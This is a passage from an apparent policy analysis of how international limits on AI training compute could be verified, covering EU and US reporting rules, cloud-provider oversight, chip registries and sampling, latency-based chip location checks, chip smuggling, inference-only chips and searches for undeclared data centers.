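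The first is more doubtful. War on the Rocks argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to accept, because it reveals more than forbidden runs. The same data on chip inventories, outages and utilization could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Better analysis using AI would extract more from the same records, including old ones.

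Nuclear negotiators faced a milder version of this problem and found practical solutions. Under the US-Russian treaties, for example, inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning what they looked like, so the host country put soft covers over them first. A training cluster would need some equivalent that let inspectors confirm the amount of computation and learn little else. According to War on the Rocks, it is still conjecture whether that would work against a determined state.

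## Compute reports and the oversight of cloud providers

Nuclear safeguards start from what a state declares about its own facilities. Checks on a compute limit would probably start the same way, with reports from the model's developer or, if the developer rents chips, from the cloud provider. Neither report proves much alone. A report is better evidence if it has to agree with many other records, and if the company that filed it doesn't control those records.

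### What a developer reports, and when

The EU has the most detailed duty of this kind. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It is hard to say when a developer "learns" this. In a study released by the Joint Research Centre (2025), Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer could notify.

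| Point in development | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough design and the most computation available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Approximate number of parameters and amount of data |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and a better estimate |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration |
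| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements |
| End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | The total |

They favor the fourth point, when the developer has a confident estimate but has not yet used most of the computation. Elsewhere in the study, they say this can be as early as four weeks before training. If it is only days before, the two-week allowance lets the notice arrive after training has begun. That matters little in the EU, which does not forbid the run, but under a ban the verifier would need the notice before training starts.

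The notice must include evidence about the threshold. Erben and colleagues would ask for the number and type of chips in each phase of training, the expected utilization and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, a timeline, and the calculation with its assumptions. They would also want a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. A developer that keeps updating one model may never have a clear moment of commitment, so they suggest that it give notice when it commits to a program of training that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

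The developer can argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Before training, though, the developer can do little more than compare the model's design with those of existing models.

A developer that claims to be just under the threshold sends no notice. But the AI Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model's training computation, training time and energy use, and to hand over the relevant parts on request. The Commission can therefore ask for this documentation even without a notice.

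### Checking the figure against other records

The simplest check compares the two estimates of training computation, one calculated from the model and one from the chips. Erben and colleagues could compare them for 23 models, where they differed by a factor of about 1.4. Because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, the researchers treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance.

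Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Both formulas give about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. If the developer reports only 15 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, while the second still gives 3 × 10²⁵. The Commission could ask about the mismatch, although the two figures differ by far less than a factor of ten. A more careful developer would also claim to have used only 3,000 of the chips. Both formulas would then give about 9 × 10²⁴, so comparing them would not reveal the false report.

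Electricity records offer a third estimate. If each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 10,000 of them use about 30 gigawatt-hours over 90 days and 3,000 use about 9. A bill for 30 gigawatt-hours would contradict the false report, but the developer could reply that the other 7,000 chips had been answering users' questions, which the bill alone could not disprove.

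In an annex, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator combine the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower number. If the estimates are 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10²⁵, below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, above it. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower estimate, so a developer can lower the result a lot by understating just one of them. For a ban, using the higher estimate seems safer.

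Detailed records would make false reports harder to write, but Erben and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes a log for each chip unwieldy. They would let developers submit averages for the whole cluster instead. This is sensible for honest developers, but it would also make false reports easier to write, because a dishonest developer would have far fewer numbers to invent.

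The researchers also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for the amount of computation declared, which could flag even a consistent false report. But a developer with better data or algorithms would attract the same suspicion, so such a result justifies little more than questions.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about a consistent false report, since hiding the work of 7,000 chips would involve some of the engineers who ran them. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for staff at both developers and cloud providers.

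### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Its guidelines (European Commission, 2025), issued about two weeks before the duties took effect, contain a chapter on enforcement and an annex on training compute.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

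These powers make it risky for a developer to submit a false figure, but they do not give the Commission an independent measurement. Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can compare a developer's documents with one another, but that it or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to confirm them directly.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing powerful models or had very large clusters. The department sent a mandatory survey to these companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September.

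The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required anyone in the United States who was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned one in the next six months, to notify the department by email every quarter. Anyone acquiring a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second would also have had to notify the department. The department would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that complying would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

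The reporting burden was light, and the system had gaps. The cluster trigger corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A cluster of 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months at 40% utilization without triggering it, so the government would have depended on the developer to report the run. Reports were also only quarterly. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 29-day run could finish it two months before the next notice was due on 15 July. Few companies would plan so large a run that quickly, but a lower threshold would cover smaller runs, which could more easily be planned and finished between notices.

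President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposed rule. Its legal basis included the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial preparedness, so a later president could try again if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

A separate proposal from January 2024 would make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal's provisions on AI training and on foreign companies that resell American cloud services depend on the revoked order. The duty of US providers to identify their own foreign customers goes back to a January 2021 White House order, from Trump's first term, on foreign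 hackers who rent American servers.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an export control, would have let providers in many countries import more chips if they accepted strict security and reporting conditions, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The law firm Reed Smith reported in May 2025 that the government had told officials not to enforce the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists it as defunct.

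A narrower export rule took effect on 15 January 2026. To get case-by-case review of a license to sell H200-class chips to China or Macau, an exporter must certify that the buyer will screen its remote customers (Federal Register, 2026). The application must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are based there.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to file a calculation of their training computation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both states rely largely on developers to recognize that they have passed the threshold.

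| Measure | What it asks for | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notice and evidence from the developer | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Information on large models and clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US quarterly reporting rule | Notices of large runs and clusters | Proposed, apparently never finalized |
| US cloud-customer rule | Identity of foreign customers and the existence of certain training runs | Proposed, not enacted |
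| AI Diffusion Rule | Security and reporting conditions on chip exports | Defunct |
| US rule on H200-class exports | Buyer's screening of remote customers, and a list of some of them | Took effect in January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety information and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety information and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### What a cloud provider can see

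Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, so a verifier can ask the provider as well as the developer. To bill customers, a provider has to know who they are, which chips they used and for how long. It also knows how those chips are connected, because it built the network.

A provider that rented 10,000 H100s to one customer for 90 days can calculate that the customer performed at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. At the usual utilization of 20% to 60%, the total would be between 1.5 and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues think that using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough would be evidence of a large training run. Records of data traffic between the servers would make the evidence clearer, and providers already collect much of this information.

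The provider cannot tell from a bill how many parameters or training tokens the customer used, or whether the customer trained one large model or several small ones. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's software and data, which contracts and encryption usually prevent. The FLOP figure is therefore an upper bound on the compute used in any single run at that provider.

Cloud providers can also act on what they learn. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can restrict or shut off a customer's access at any stage. If a government discovered a violation on exported chips, taking back the chips would be much harder than cutting off cloud access.

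### Know-your-customer rules and the objections

Banks must check their customers' identities to make money laundering harder. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government apply the same idea to companies that rent out computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue more broadly that these companies should have legal duties related to AI development. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, so these papers do not independently support one another.

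The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the fullest official proposal for identifying cloud customers. It would require providers to form a reasonable belief about the true identity of each foreign customer and of whoever ultimately owns the account. Providers could choose their methods according to the risk, but they would need a procedure for customers they could not identify, such as refusing to open the account. They would have to keep identification records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

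The proposal also covers resellers, companies that buy cloud services and sell them on. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran similar checks, and would have to drop a reseller within 30 days of evidence that it was not running them. If a foreign customer trained a model that met the department's technical conditions, the provider would report the training run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses.

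Companies had objected to parts of this plan since the department first asked for comments in 2021. Most expected substantial costs, and some warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Others doubted that the checks would work, since skilled hackers know how to get around them. The think tank ITIF shared the government's goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed solutions would be ineffective. i2Coalition also raised concerns in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Its members include cloud providers and web hosts, most of them small or medium-sized.

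The department responded by letting providers adapt the checks to their size and risks, and by offering exemptions to those that followed good security practices. A compute limit allows a stronger reply, because most of the cost comes from checking every foreign account, while the limit concerns only very large customers, which small web hosts don't have. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. A provider probably already knows a good deal about a customer who spends that much.

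This reply weakens as the limit falls. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, a training run costs about $1.4 million. Many ordinary companies spend that much on cloud computing, so providers would have to report on them too.

A hacker can rent a server for a day with a false name and a stolen card. Evasion is harder for someone who needs thousands of chips for months, because they have to keep paying and they attract attention. A well-funded customer could still hide behind shell companies, so the checks would have to identify the real owner.

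Privacy is a stronger objection. Commenters worried about compatibility with European data protection law, and Erben and colleagues expect cloud providers to resist measures that could expose their clients' secrets. A report limited to a customer's identity and chip-hours does not require anyone to read the customer's data. Still, a competitor who saw a sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours could infer that a new model is on the way, so the regulator would have to keep the reports confidential.

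Some proposals would require cloud providers to check more than a customer's identity. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a scheme in which providers alert the government when a developer uses much more computation than its stated project needs. To do this, a provider would have to ask what the project is and judge whether the answer is plausible. That is more intrusive than counting chip-hours, and the customer can easily give a false answer.

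### A run split among three providers

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires a cloud provider to report any customer who passes that amount. A developer rents about 13,000 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days. At 40% utilization, each provider supplies 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reports nothing. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer exceeded the limit by 20% if it used all of that compute to train one model.

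The obvious way to catch developers who split their computing across providers is to require providers to report customers whose use is well below the limit, and to have one regulator add up each customer's use across providers. If providers report every customer above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without appearing in any report. In general, the number of providers needed is greater than the limit divided by the reporting level. A lower reporting level makes evasion harder but means reporting more lawful customers.

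For the addition to work, all three providers must identify the customer in the same way, even if it uses a different subsidiary for each contract. They must also report chip types and chip-hours in a common format, and the regulator must add up the chip-hours over a period at least as long as a training run, which could be a year. The Department of Commerce's proposal would not have made this possible, because it covered only foreign customers and did not require providers to report how much computation those customers had used.

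The scheme also fails if the third provider is in a country that does not share its reports, because the regulator then sees only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no breach. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU could not run such a system without help from other governments.

Even a complete total would not prove a violation. The customer may have trained three separate models of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which this law allows, or used most of the chips for inference. Heavy data traffic among the three sites would suggest that they were training one model at the same time. But the developer could use the sites one after another, saving the partly trained model at the first and continuing at the second. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the saved files would be about 5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over an hour.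 That transfer would be easy to miss among the ordinary traffic of a large cloud customer.

The total is therefore a reason to ask the customer to explain its work. A regulator that treated it as proof of a violation would accuse many companies that simply use several clouds.

### When the provider is the developer, or the state is the violator

Cloud reports help because the provider has its own records and, usually, no reason to lie for a customer. This independent check is lost when the provider and the customer are the same company. Google trains its main models in its own data centers, and Meta, which announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, owns much of its computing power. No outside customer receives a bill, and the developer controls the record of chip-hours. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that data from cloud providers may be less valuable in such cases. These cases matter a great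 deal because the companies with the most chips are among the most likely to approach a high limit.

A government can still require these companies to keep records, audit them, and prosecute them for false statements. When the government is the violator, those remedies are lost too. It could order a cloud provider to leave a customer out of its reports, or train the model in a military data center that has no customers. Its regulator would then pass false totals to the treaty body, and the provider's staff would have no domestic authority to report the falsehood to.

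The American rule on H200-class exports has a similar weakness. The exporter certifies that the Chinese buyer will screen its remote users, but the buyer is subject to Chinese law. If the Chinese government wanted to use the chips for a secret training run, the buyer would find it hard to refuse or to report it. An independent laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States, but only to confirm their technical specifications.

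## Counting and locating AI chips

A government that controls both the developer and the cloud provider can make their reports agree. It has less control over outside evidence of how many chips it owns, because few factories make them. Counting new chips looks feasible, but chips already in use are much harder to count, and some may never be found.

### How far the comparison with uranium goes

Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or, if run longer in a different configuration, for bombs. Safeguards therefore account for the material instead of forbidding the equipment. The same approach suits AI chips because they also have lawful uses.

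AI chips are also very hard to make in secret. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that shipping one of ASML's lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, and they consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible at present. China has come closest to having its own supply chain. Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If China ever stops needing them, a verifier will have to count chips inside Chinese factories, with China's consent.

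Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. Inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, and small measurement errors add up. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so an inventory can balance exactly.

Other differences make cheating easier. Shavit's figures imply that the world had fewer than two million AI chips in 2022, and manufacturers have sold millions more since. Many older chips lack the security features that his design needs, and governments may be unable to locate them. *The Closing Window* rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Chips are also small and give off no radiation, so a truck can carry hundreds of them across a border without setting off a detector.

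Owners replace their chips every few years, so a registry has to keep up with constant sales and scrapping. Shavit expects untracked old chips to matter less as new ones get faster. That holds if the limit rises with frontier training compute, but not if the limit is fixed, because an old H100 still performs as many FLOP per day as when it was new.

The most serious difference is that training does not use up chips. Uranium put into a bomb is missing from the stockpile, but a chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its registered rack.

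### From the factory to the scrapyard

In 2024, researchers from OpenAI and several universities proposed a global registry with a unique identifier for each AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. Later proposals, including Plan A, fill in some of the steps. The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily, published Plan A in July 2026, as Semafor reported.

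The record starts at the factory, where manufacturers often burn a serial number into a chip. Inspectors can read the number both from the chip itself and through software, and the registry would store it with the chip's type and date. The verifier also has to make sure that the factory makes no unrecorded chips. It can compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory from other companies. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI chips and phone chips share some infrastructure, so monitors would also have to check production lines that supposedly make something else. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that the verifier cannot track.

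The seller and the buyer of a chip would each report the sale, and the registry would change the recorded owner only if the two reports matched. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A as requiring buyers to register, accept inspections and get permission before they resell. A shipment can disappear between one registered company and the next, so the registry needs to treat a late delivery as a possible theft.

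Business records help with counting and locating AI chips. Fithian observes that the chips are expensive capital goods that leave paper trails when companies make them, sell them and write them off. A firm that hid $10 million of equipment from the US tax authorities would lose a large deduction. These records are good evidence against a private smuggler, but they are less reliable against a state that wants to hide chips, because the state also runs the tax office.

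When a chip is installed, the registry would record its building and preferably its server. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments granted access, because it needs no new technology. Scher and colleagues propose that each country gather its AI chips in a smaller number of declared data centers, which would also give inspectors fewer places to visit.

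Later inspections check whether the record is still accurate. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the operator to produce those chips. A matching number shows that the operator has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector also looks for physical tampering and reads any activity log stored on the chip. An operator who does not want foreign inspectors in the building can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

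A resale repeats the transfer step, but disposal is easier to neglect. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s reports 5% of them as broken each year. If nobody examines the scrap, the operator could report 5,000 working chips as broken and move them to another building, where they would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. To prevent this, an inspector would have to see the chips destroyed before they were removed from the registry.

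### How many chips to check

If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing, one random check finds its chip present with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* checks all find their chips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of discovering at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The result is nearly the same for a registry of 10,000 chips and one of 10 million, so sampling seems to require very few checks even for a large registry.

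But a training run needs a certain number of chips, however many the country has. 80 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and as the country's stock grows, they become a smaller share of it and harder to find. The table shows the checks needed in a country with a million H100s if a cheat removes just enough of them to reach the limit in a year.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips removed | Share of the stock | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
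|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 0.8% | About 370 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.08% | About 3,700 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.008% | About 37,000 |

Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If technicians have swapped servers or mistyped numbers, so that 0.5% of the entries in an honest registry are wrong, 300 checks will turn up at least one mismatch 78% of the time. If the verifier made an accusation after every mismatch, false alarms would be intolerably common. The verifier would have to give the operator time to find the chip, and would also have to compare the number of mismatches with what is normal at similar sites.

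Shavit used similar reasoning to estimate the staff needed for a worldwide system. He assumed that there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that inspectors could tell from a chip's logs whether it had been used in a forbidden run. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would take at least about 1,300 of these chips. To have a 90% chance of finding one chip used in such a run, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

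That is encouraging for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. The number of inspectors also rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, so the estimate is only as accurate as the guess about that stock.

### Measuring distance by delay

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so several proposals would check a chip's location remotely by measuring how long it takes to respond to a message. Response time is harder to fake than a location the chip reports. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server.

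Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a signal takes one millisecond to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. In optical fiber, light travels only about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, which reduces the distance to 100 kilometers. The verifier can rely on the shorter distance only if it is sure that the signal went by fiber, because an operator with a radio link could answer from farther away.

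Slow equipment and indirect cables lengthen the delay, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A chip 2,500 kilometers from the server needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer, so a smuggler cannot make it seem nearby simply by having it report a false location. Using several servers gives a better estimate, because the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each reply time. Even so, a reply after ten milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, and reply times to a server in Singapore could not show whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the water in Malaysia.

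Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that developers had demonstrated the method on H100s, but a demonstration with cooperative owners is weak evidence that it would work with a hostile one. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can put it in an ordinary computer close to the server, which then answers as if it were the chip while the chip is in another country. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem, and MIRI notes that manufacturers did not design current chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker. Shavit agrees that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. Remote checks would therefore reduce the number of inspection visits but not replace them.

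A missing response is also hard to interpret. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off, or in a secure facility without an outside connection. Older chips without a suitable key cannot be checked this way.

A chip in the right place may still be used by the wrong customer. The Chinese company Alibaba rented computing power from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Alibaba did not need to move any chips to China to use them. The delay also doesn't show whether a chip is being used to train a model or to answer questions.

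### What smugglers have managed so far

American export controls provide the best evidence on how easily chips escape supervision. The New York Times found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and the Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that secretly reached China within three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of diversion, but Transformer listed a good deal, including both of these reports.

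Erich Grunewald, who studies chip controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the AI chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others as many as 10,000.

The cases have since grown larger. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The charges have not been proven in court. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored a bill against smuggling, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

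At $40,000 per chip, $1 billion buys 25,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months at 40% utilization. So if all of one quarter's smuggled chips went to a single buyer, they could have supported a training run at California's threshold. Such a run would still be well short of the frontier. Fithian estimates OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably over four to six months.

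These cases show that many chips would already be missing from any future registry. The sampling formula cannot help find them, because inspectors can only ask for chips on the list. Nobody knows what share of the smuggling the cases represent. They also do not show that a registry would fail, because no system tracked the chips after they left the first buyer.

### American location rules and China's distrust

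The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, comes closest to a legal duty to track chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but reports conflict on what that version required. Asianet Newsable, relying on a press release from the House committee on China, reported that the bill required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepted existing business practices as a security mechanism.

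The act's wording in December 2026 may explain the conflict. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. A company might then be able to comply with good records alone. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though it had not by 4 December.

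A second measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their reports of illegal exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval.

On 30 November 2026, before any law required it, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for audits by the US government. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it does not show whether tracking would work against an owner who tampers with the software or the chip. It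 also does not cover American data centers or buyers who are not neoclouds.

China has reason to distrust such a system. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry also rejected allegations of espionage involving Nvidia as a smear, though that dispute is not specifically about tracking.

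The worry about tracking is reasonable, because software that shows an American agency where Chinese chips are could also reveal military sites, and China would learn nothing about American chips in return. A treaty would need a system that applies to both countries and that both can inspect.

### Chips that run only approved models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed making the count easier by changing the chips. Under their plan, which they call a hardwired pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would register the existing chips, check that they are not being used for training, and phase them out as the new ones became available. Eichengreen and colleagues, who are among the researchers, think such a pause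 could last a decade or more.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) explains that generating text takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and uses less than 10% of a general-purpose chip's arithmetic capacity. A chip with much less arithmetic capacity could therefore generate text about as quickly, although it would be slow to read long prompts.

Slower arithmetic alone would not stop a determined state. If a chip had 5% of an H100's speed in training, a run would take 20 times as many chips. A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 160,000 chips, which would be hard to hide, but one of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 1,600. Similarly, MIRI says the specialized inference chips already on the market would probably be inefficient at training but might still be usable.

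Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, says the new chips would restrict the operations needed for training and could accept only approved models. This is difficult because training consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as inference, and a list of approved models depends on security features that an owner might defeat. The most convincing version builds an approved model's parameters permanently into the circuits, so software cannot change them. The verifier can then check one design at the factory instead of monitoring millions of chips.

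A model-specific chip is useless for any other model, so owners might have to replace the hardware if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Eichengreen and colleagues say that such chips already exist but are not very attractive commercially, because developers replace their best models so often. A pause would remove that disadvantage.

It would also stop much lawful training. The researchers suggest scientific preserves, where an international body would let scientists use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. That would keep some research going, but every preserve would hold the kind of chips that someone trying to evade the limit would want.

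Another drawback is reduced competition. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the developers of frontier models could become privileged monopolists without regulation. Smaller companies raised the same concern about a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. A freeze would make that gap permanent. If approved models were built into the chips, a newcomer could not rent the hardware to catch up.

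In return, the plan addresses a problem that inspections cannot solve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As their computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In its example, cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and ending the production of training-capable chips would remove most of the growth in computing power that drives it.

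The plan still depends on finding the old chips. It acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census. The plan aims to stop training that goes significantly beyond today's best models, and a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to do that, so a census that missed 5,000 chips would hardly matter. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, 5,000 missing H100s would be enough for about 60 forbidden runs a year.

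### The surveillance objection

The United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way as Plan A would regulate AI chips, Astral Codex Ten says in reply to critics who called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Drug manufacturers and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections. Pharmacies must also show that their stocks are secure and record sales in a database that doctors in the state can consult. People who don't make or use these drugs hardly notice the rules. There are fewer AI chip factories than drug factories, and larger companies own them, so the chip rules should be easier to enforce.

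The essay's estimate that regulation would raise chip prices by a few percent is a guess. The essay also mentions problems besides price that the drug rules have caused, including extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages.

The comparison is a convincing defense of an inventory of data-center chips. An H100 costs about as much as a car, so nobody has one in a phone or laptop, and the registry would mostly list companies. The comparison is less convincing for some other measures in Plan A. The plan would eventually put software on the chips that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, and no foreign government has that power over an American pharmacy. Tom's Hardware also points out that a criminal who gained control of such a switch could shut down lawful users' chips.

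The objection also gets stronger as the limit falls. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so it can leave those devices alone for now. If production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider capping sales with tradable permits or redesigning consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Shavit leaves personal computers out of his system because he considers policing them highly unacceptable, and he accepts that small training runs will therefore escape detection. The critics would be right about a government that refused to accept that gap, because it would have to register private computers.

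## Searching for undeclared data centers

A registry cannot list chips that disappeared before it began, so a verifier also has to look for buildings where those chips might be running. Running them takes electricity, cooling equipment and staff. How much of this an outsider could notice depends mainly on the size of the site, and therefore on the training limit, because a lower limit can be broken at a smaller site.

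### How much power a forbidden run needs

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. A 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 of them, which would take about 380 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,500 chips and 42 megawatts. A verifier enforcing a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore concentrate on sites above 10 megawatts, at least while H100s were typical. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would require searching for much smaller sites, because 80 chips drawing about 100 kilowatts would reach that limit within a year.

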